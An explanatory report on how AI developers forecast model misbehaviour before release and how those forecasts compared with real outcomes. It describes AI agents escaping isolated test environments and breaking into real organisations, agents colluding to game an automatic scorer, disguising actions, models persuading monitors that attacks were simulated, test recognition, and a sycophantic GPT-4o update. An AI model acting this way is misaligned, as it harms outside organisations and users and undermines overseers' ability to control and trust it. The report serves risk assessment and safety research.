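The average score would have favoured the simulation if the fabricated facts category had been excluded, but the simulation would have done much worse if lying about tools had been excluded. The study found no evidence that the simulation is better than the baseline, but because the result depends so much on one or two categories, the test can't establish that it is no better.

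The table also shows why a developer might still want the simulation. It correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, a warning that a forecast of no change can never give. But it predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, would become rarer. Calculator hacking instead became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

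### Does it beat hard test prompts?

To test the second hypothesis, the team compared the simulation with a method OpenAI already used, which relies on difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, the team related three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their real rates, then used that relationship to forecast GPT-5.4's real rate from its test result.

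The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories. To test whether this could be luck, the team reversed the sign of the difference in every possible combination of categories, which gives 512 possible averages. Of these, 24 (4.69%) were at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual average.

The results for non-violent wrongdoing show the weakness of the hard prompts. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts in this category, so the older method forecast a rate of only 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. A perfect score on a fixed set of prompts can't show whether the failure rate in ordinary use is one in a million or one in ten thousand.

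### Did the release bring new kinds of misbehaviour?

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would appear in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies more often than about three times per 100,000. The team's audit of real conversations found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold follows from the size of the sample. A behaviour that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team assumed that its audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. It also assumed that there were at most ten new types, so the chance of missing at least one was below 5%.

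The assumption of a perfect audit is hard to check because nobody knows what the audit missed. In a back-test, the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns only one, fairly common behaviour.

OpenAI has tested a different monitor, which it uses on its own coding agents, by removing the description of one known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checking whether it still detected that type. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the monitor would still have rated 95% of the serious cases at least moderate in severity, but it would have rated fewer than half of them as serious. At the time, human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated serious or worse, so they could have missed many cases of misbehaviour that the instructions didn't describe.

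In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some unknown failures will inevitably appear only in real use, and proposes looking for them in how users respond to the model's replies. This can help a developer fix a problem quickly, but not forecast it.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 adds so little

Across 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This seems hard to reconcile with the forecasts' failure to beat a prediction of no change.

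This happens because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for remarks about being tested to 322.3 for fabricated facts. Any method that forecasts high rates for the common behaviours and low rates for the rare ones will have a high correlation. Similarly, forecasting tomorrow's temperature in 20 cities by repeating today's will give a high correlation, because Cairo is nearly always hotter than Reykjavik, but it doesn't help predict whether Cairo will get hotter.

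On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation and the "no change" method perform about equally well. Their correlations with the real rates are 0.88 and 0.87, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

Comparing forecast changes with actual changes removes the permanent differences between categories. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the two is only about 0.4, again on a logarithmic scale. It rises to about 0.7 when calculator hacking, which had a very large forecast error, is excluded, so the simulation seems to contain some information about change.

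Williams and colleagues say the simulation did poorly against "no change" because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's and because the simulation has a persistent bias that matters most when little has changed. The simulation was closer than "no change" in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The first comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because it includes only cases in which a forecast of no change must be wrong.

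### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know which problems will get worse. In the categories that both methods covered, there were 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%), and hard test prompts did so for seven (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time.

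The simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even when its estimates of the rates are wrong. The team compares the old and new models within the same simulation, so a bias that affects both equally doesn't change the predicted direction. For hate, the simulation gave 14.3 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The real rates were 17.8 and 39.0, so both estimates were too low, but the simulation correctly predicted an increase.

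The 92% figure needs some caution because nine of its 13 cases come from back-tests on earlier releases, although the team attributes it to the GPT-5.4 study in a forum post on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In the four GPT-5.4 cases, the simulation's predictions were all right, and predictions from hard prompts were right in two. Three of the six wrong predictions from hard prompts overall concerned extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong.

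The 1.5 threshold also depends on the real change, which a developer can't know before release. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and hard prompts were right 16 times.

In practice, a developer needs to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a large change. It predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those, and in seven the real change was also at least 1.5-fold.

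### Errors from the environment and from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because users wrote different things to the new model than they had to the old one, or because the new model behaved differently in the simulation than in the real ChatGPT. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on a sample of its own real conversations after release. Since these prompts were what users had actually written to GPT-5.4, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment.

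The two errors multiply:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate on the new model's own prompts) × (rate on the new model's own prompts ÷ forecast)

Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the simulation gives 20 on the new model's own prompts, and the real rate is 40. The forecast is four times too low, with a factor of two from the change in prompts and another from the difference between the simulated and real environments. If the real rate were 10, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

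For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it used different software from the real service to generate the simulated replies, and says it has since fixed this.

If so, the method should do better in future, but the fix needs to be tested on a later release. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, OpenAI still described the method as experimental and its biases as sometimes significant.

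The choice of old conversations also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions and made other adjustments during those periods. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period, and now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

### Forecasts from public conversations

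Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free use of older OpenAI models. The team took 100,000 of the conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies, and compared the results with real ChatGPT use.

Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close decision.

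Outside testers are also at a disadvantage because, unlike OpenAI's graders, they can't read the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which often reveals a deception. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning, the average error for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The forecasts were also much less accurate for misbehaviour associated with agents than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, identified six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents that use tools or do long tasks. The forecasts' errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and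 3% consisted only of a greeting. Public data of this kind is therefore least useful for the AI agents that many of the newest risk models are about.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging how often each one misbehaved. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, and for these the two rankings correlated at 0.97. Such close agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios to look for dangerous behaviour, while WildChat contains ordinary conversations. One explanation is that ordinary misbehaviour predicts dangerous misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday faults, such as made-up facts, may instead strongly influence both rankings. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

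### The developer as forecaster, measurer and reporter

OpenAI made the forecasts, chose the categories, supplied the grader, measured the outcome and decided what to publish. It also has a commercial interest in the result. The registration makes it harder to change the forecasts or the scoring rule unnoticed. But outsiders have to trust the team's statement that nobody saw the outcomes before 21 April, and they can't check the misbehaviour counts themselves because the logs are private.

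The paper reports that the method failed to beat "no change" over all 20 categories, along with the 21-fold error and two corrections that weakened the case for the method. OpenAI's public summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error of 1.5 times and says that the method is substantially better than both baselines when rates change a lot. It doesn't mention the failure to beat "no change", so a reader of the summary alone would get too favourable an impression.

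Public data resolves only part of the objection. With WildChat, an outsider can make a forecast without OpenAI's permission, choose a different grader and publish the prediction before OpenAI reports anything. But scoring the forecast requires the real rate, which only OpenAI can measure. The evidence that WildChat is a reasonable substitute also comes from OpenAI, which compared it with its private logs, and covers only OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI model might judge other OpenAI models too leniently. Almost nothing changed when they repeated the ranking with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

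An independent auditor could check the outcome directly by applying the registered grading instructions to a random sample of the logs and having people read some of the results. The auditor would not need to run the simulation or publish any conversations.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

Replaying conversations can't measure very rare behaviour, and OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a service with billions of conversations would produce hundreds of cases. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit may still be too high to be reassuring.

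*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed mainly at Anthropic, for looking beyond the sample of queries tested. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query (a prompt to the model) will produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. The model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and answer it once. A single try would almost certainly miss this, but many tries, or the probabilities the model calculates for its own words, can reveal it.

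The researchers then look at the worst queries in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that it tends to follow a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.034%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.25%. The natural logarithm of the probability goes from about −8 to −6, so its magnitude shrinks by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1.1% and the riskiest in 100,000 about 3.4%, both higher than any probability found in the test.

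Small probabilities add up over many queries, as they do over repeated red-team attempts. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance that at least one query in the whole deployment gets a dangerous answer, by drawing queries at random from the extended curve.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

To evaluate the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. They forecast the behaviour of older Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

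Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes and models, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the riskiest, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

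The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The power-law method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term. The forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The forecasts of whether some query would get a harmful answer in more than half of all tries were correct 75% of the time.

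The researchers also forecast misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, covering different jobs and personalities, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a forecast matters most. These results cover only multiple-choice answers, and choosing an answer is quite different from taking the action.

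A more basic limitation is that the same language model wrote both the test queries and the "deployment" queries. The study therefore shows that the method can extrapolate from a small sample to a larger one of the same kind, but not what will happen when criminals change their questions after seeing the answers, or when users find new uses for a system. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such shifts, and that their deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as their tests. OpenAI's study covers behaviour that is much less rare, but it compares its forecasts with what real users later received.

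Estimating elicitation probabilities for replayed conversations could combine the two approaches. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest replaying more of the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the unequal sampling. Neither method would reveal a failure that depends on a new tool if none of the old conversations involves anything similar.

### How much of the gap between tests and real use remains

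Replayed conversations seem to be a good answer to Bengio and colleagues' concern about models that recognise tests. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests were often recognisable from their format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py".

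Agents are harder to simulate realistically because they act on files, websites and other systems that change over time. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model generate the tools' responses. This simulator was quite convincing when it had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a third model had to pick the real version from a real and a simulated one, it chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked those aids.

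OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-5.5, replaying work its employees had given to coding agents. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly always in minor ways. The team had checked that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulation as in real use. This check tests the simulated environment, but it is weaker evidence about a new model, because the new model may use the tools in ways the old one never did.

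The graders' dependence on the models' reasoning may become a more serious problem. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the testing organisation Apollo as saying that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests are not substantial evidence about its alignment, because it so often recognised that it was being tested. Realistic conversations would help with models recognising tests, but not with reasoning that graders can't follow. If a model hides a deception from the grader both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast and the later count will match even though both are too low.

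## Serious incidents that earlier testing did not anticipate

Developers can't forecast a serious event by replaying ordinary conversations if it happens only a few times, during unusual tasks. But after such an event, investigators can compare what happened with what the developer had tested and estimated beforehand. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found several such events, in which AI models taking cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of real organisations.

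An earlier assessment can be wrong about the kind of event, its severity or its frequency. Suppose a risk model predicts that a coding agent will delete one useful file a year, at a cost of $1,000. If the agent sends a file to a competitor instead, the model omits that kind of event and needs a new chain of steps to cover it. If the agent deletes a whole customer database, the model includes the right kind of event but greatly underestimates the damage. If the agent deletes a file every week, only the frequency is wrong.

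Investigations can show how assessments fail but not how often, because hardly anyone investigates an assessment after an uneventful year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It described the test environment as "highly isolated", with no direct access to the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and, between 11 and 13 July, took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

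Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which OpenAI had first described as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on tasks they couldn't solve.

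OpenAI had anticipated part of this. According to its technical report, it designed the environment's controls to address risks such as "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". It had also studied for years how models cheat on tests. But it had not expected agents in separate runs to find one another and share their discoveries, and it calls the attack the first known case of its kind. OpenAI therefore failed to anticipate the kind of event as well as its severity.

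Cooperation between agents can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of escaping from its test environment. The chance that at least one escapes is 63%, and the average number of escapes is one. If the first agent to escape tells all the others how, and they escape too, the chance of any escape is still 63%, but the average number rises to about 630. A red team that tested one agent at a time would measure the 0.1% correctly but miss the possibility that one escape leads to all the others.

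### The warnings before the attack

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had evidence that its agents were reaching the internet. On 8 May, during training, an agent with a task it couldn't complete tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw signs of it. An alert on 27 June led responders to an evaluation in which agents were passing messages through shared software, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that software. OpenAI took the affected installation offline, added protections and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the day before the events leading to the attack began.

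These were precursors in the strict sense, since they shared much of the causal chain of the later attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents. But hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. To judge how well such alerts predict an attack, a modeller would also need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by one.

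Whether any model had solved a task was another possible predictor. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and Wijk and colleagues write that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

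### What Anthropic had estimated

Anthropic had published more explicit judgements about the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models deployed in summer 2025 and concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR warned that there might be other worrying behaviours nobody had detected, and said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

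Neither statement includes a number, and both are about catastrophes. The break-ins of 2026 were serious but not catastrophic, so they don't contradict either statement. To make such an estimate testable, a developer would also have to say how often less serious events should occur if the estimate is right.

METR's remark about public use rested on an incomplete record. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's systems during an evaluation. Anthropic didn't discover the break-in until August, so neither METR nor Anthropic could take it into account in March. The remark was still accurate, because the break-in didn't happen in public use.

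A METR study of AI agents at four companies came closer to a warning. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of the study, METR concluded in May that agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which they run outside their developer's control. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments robust. The study identified the right general kind of risk two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but "plausibly" is too vague to score against what happened.

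### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and a fuller analysis, which added a fourth incident, in September. All four took place in hacking exercises built by the security company Irregular. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

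| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside organisation's systems and read one person's personal information | Assumed the target was part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
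| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it recognised a real target |

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now describes two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuing its task.

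The revised judgement rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%), but a notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

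The change of mind matters for anyone judging predictions against these events. If a forecaster had predicted that no misaligned model would attack an outside organisation in the first half of 2026, the prediction would have looked correct in July and wrong in September, although the events were the same.

In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models then known to be involved had stopped after recognising a real target. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three cases were too few to be sure. Anthropic had to revise this observation after researchers reran that model from the moment it had stopped and found that it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

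### What the earlier tests had left out

Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had seen milder examples and described them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents more severe cases of known failures.

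That description is fair for studying the models' character but too generous for a risk model, because "recklessness" covers everything from a careless shortcut to an attack on a hospital. A risk model has to specify the chain of events that leads from a test exercise to a stranger's database, and Anthropic's tests had not included that chain. By this narrower standard, the tests also failed to anticipate the kind of event.

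Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and also had no solution within its permitted scope. Most of its tests may also have been too short. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at about its 1,816th action out of 2,074, so a test that ended after 1,500 actions would have shown only a model failing to solve its exercise.

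The tests of Mythos 5 did give one weak warning sign. Anthropic trained two versions, and only one included early training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of getting around an obstacle. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now believes that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

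This signal would have been hard to act on. If a developer's scores often vary by a few points for no important reason, stopping a release after every small drop would block many harmless releases. Repeating the training and the tests would make a real difference easier to see, but that is very expensive for a leading AI model.

Anthropic calls reliably detecting every failure before release an unsolved problem, because a model may encounter far more situations than anyone can test. More capable models may also take actions too complex for a test environment to simulate realistically.

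### How complete is the count?

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs. The AI agents it used to select transcripts had missed a set from runs that also had access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed set.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A program looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This makes it less likely that many cases remain undiscovered, but a search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four one time in 16.

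The reviewer's judgement can also be wrong. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. After researchers removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search found this incident, but both tools might miss a less obvious one with an equally persuasive explanation.

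Models may also alter the records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated OpenAI transcripts and found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal anything in its own four cases.

Nobody had counted any of these events before July 2026. A modeller who back-tested a risk model in June would have used a record that contained none of them, although the first known break-in had happened five months earlier. Victim reports would not have helped much either. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the attack.

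Even a complete count of incidents doesn't give a rate without the right measure of exposure. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how often a model attacks outsiders when it has an open connection and an impossible task, because most of those runs did not have both.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 open internet access, with no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. This gives some idea of how high the rate can be in such conditions, but it comes from one particular exercise. Like the one in 120 million figure, it is not a general rate.

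### Outside investigations and the August risk report

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. By early December 2026, it had not published any findings from the investigation, so the account of what the models did and why still came almost entirely from Anthropic.

METR staff have published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but those are different exercises. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more internal data but concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic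 risk in that area was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models as of 15 July, before Anthropic knew of any of the incidents. But Anthropic published it about two weeks after disclosing the first three, so it can't count as a forecast of the incidents. One heading reads "Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low", where "context-dependent" means that the misalignment appears only in particular circumstances. In another heading, Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

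Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The direction fits the events of the summer, but neither rating is numerical.

### Tests built after the event

Anthropic later built simulations to see whether its models would repeat the behaviour. One is a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Another is a set of coding and engineering tasks that a model can't complete without probing or breaking out of its test environment. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise and how often it tried to break out in the other tasks.

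| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to break out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's researchers designed the exercise to reproduce an attack they already knew Mythos 5 had carried out, so the model's 82% result is not a successful prediction of that attack. If the first version of the exercise had produced no harmful actions, they could have concluded that the simulation was unrealistic and changed it. A forecast recorded before the incident could not have been adjusted in this way to avoid failure.

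Anthropic advises caution about the rates. An automated auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly expressed the belief that the situation was at least partly fake. Anthropic can't tell how much of the behaviour would carry over to a situation the model believed was real.

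The models also rank very differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out but had the third-highest rate of severely harmful actions, while Opus 4.6 ranked third-highest for attempts to break out and second-lowest for severely harmful actions. Across the eight models, the rank correlation is zero. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but a risk modeller would be unwise to treat either test as a measure of general recklessness.

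The hacking exercise also doesn't single out the models that caused the incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, yet its 22% rate in the exercise is below the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which were not involved in any of the four incidents. The incidents therefore provide little support for the exercise's ranking, though they don't prove it wrong, since the models' histories may differ because they took different exercises.

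Results varied just as much when researchers placed newer models at decision points in the original runs. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never declined at the point where the internal research model had begun to attack outside systems. Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time in the first case and about 75% in the second. A developer who had rerun only the Mythos 5 case would have thought Opus 5 was safer than Mythos 5.1.

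A simulation built after an incident can still provide one term in a risk model, the rate of harm under the simulated conditions. Suppose an agent takes a severely harmful action in 31% of impossible tasks with unclear limits. If one real task in 10,000 is of that type, the expected number of harmful runs is 31 per million, compared with about 0.3 if one task in a million is. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often these conditions arise in real use, so the expected frequency of harm is also unknown.

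Future exercises could also serve as proper forecasts. Anthropic has made them a standard part of its pre-release tests, so it could keep the scenarios the same, use each new model's score to record a prediction about real use, and later check that prediction against its logs. The scores would be less useful if developers trained models on similar exercises, since a model might learn to pass the test without becoming more careful elsewhere.

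Running old safeguards on the incidents is a fairer back-test, because nobody designed those safeguards with these events in mind. Anthropic tried this with the classifier that reviews agents' actions in Claude Code. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic concludes that the classifier would have stopped the attacks in two of the three cases.

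OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack and improved its detection of exactly this behaviour already knowing what had happened.

### What the companies changed

Both companies isolated their test environments more strictly and began monitoring them more closely. OpenAI now restricts outbound connections through several independent controls, and its monitors can page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also extending alignment evaluations to models it uses only internally, like the prototype that drove the attack.

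Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had mostly reviewed a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It now uses a classifier that stops a run when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to checking that each task has a solution, stating the task's limits as instructions, and monitoring the runs in real time. Anthropic is also adding much longer tasks, impossible tasks, and groups of agents to its own tests.

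These changes should make similar attacks rarer, but they also mean that incident rates from early 2026 no longer describe current practice. If no break-in occurs in 2027, the reason could be better-behaved models, better isolation or fewer impossible tasks. Estimating the effect of each in a risk model would require separate evidence, such as how often the new classifiers stop an attempted escape.

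### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A much milder failure affected ordinary users in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a review published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because the test results and users' reactions were good.

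Flattery was a known problem, and OpenAI's published guidelines already told its models to avoid it, but nobody had estimated how common or how strong it would become. Such a frequent fault should be much easier to forecast than a break-in. In a later forecasting study, OpenAI replayed past conversations with a new model. The same method could have measured flattery before release if it had been one of the tracked categories.

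The user trial was a poor test because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and thought this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Training and testing therefore both favoured answers that pleased people, so the good trial result was no evidence that the model gave honest advice.

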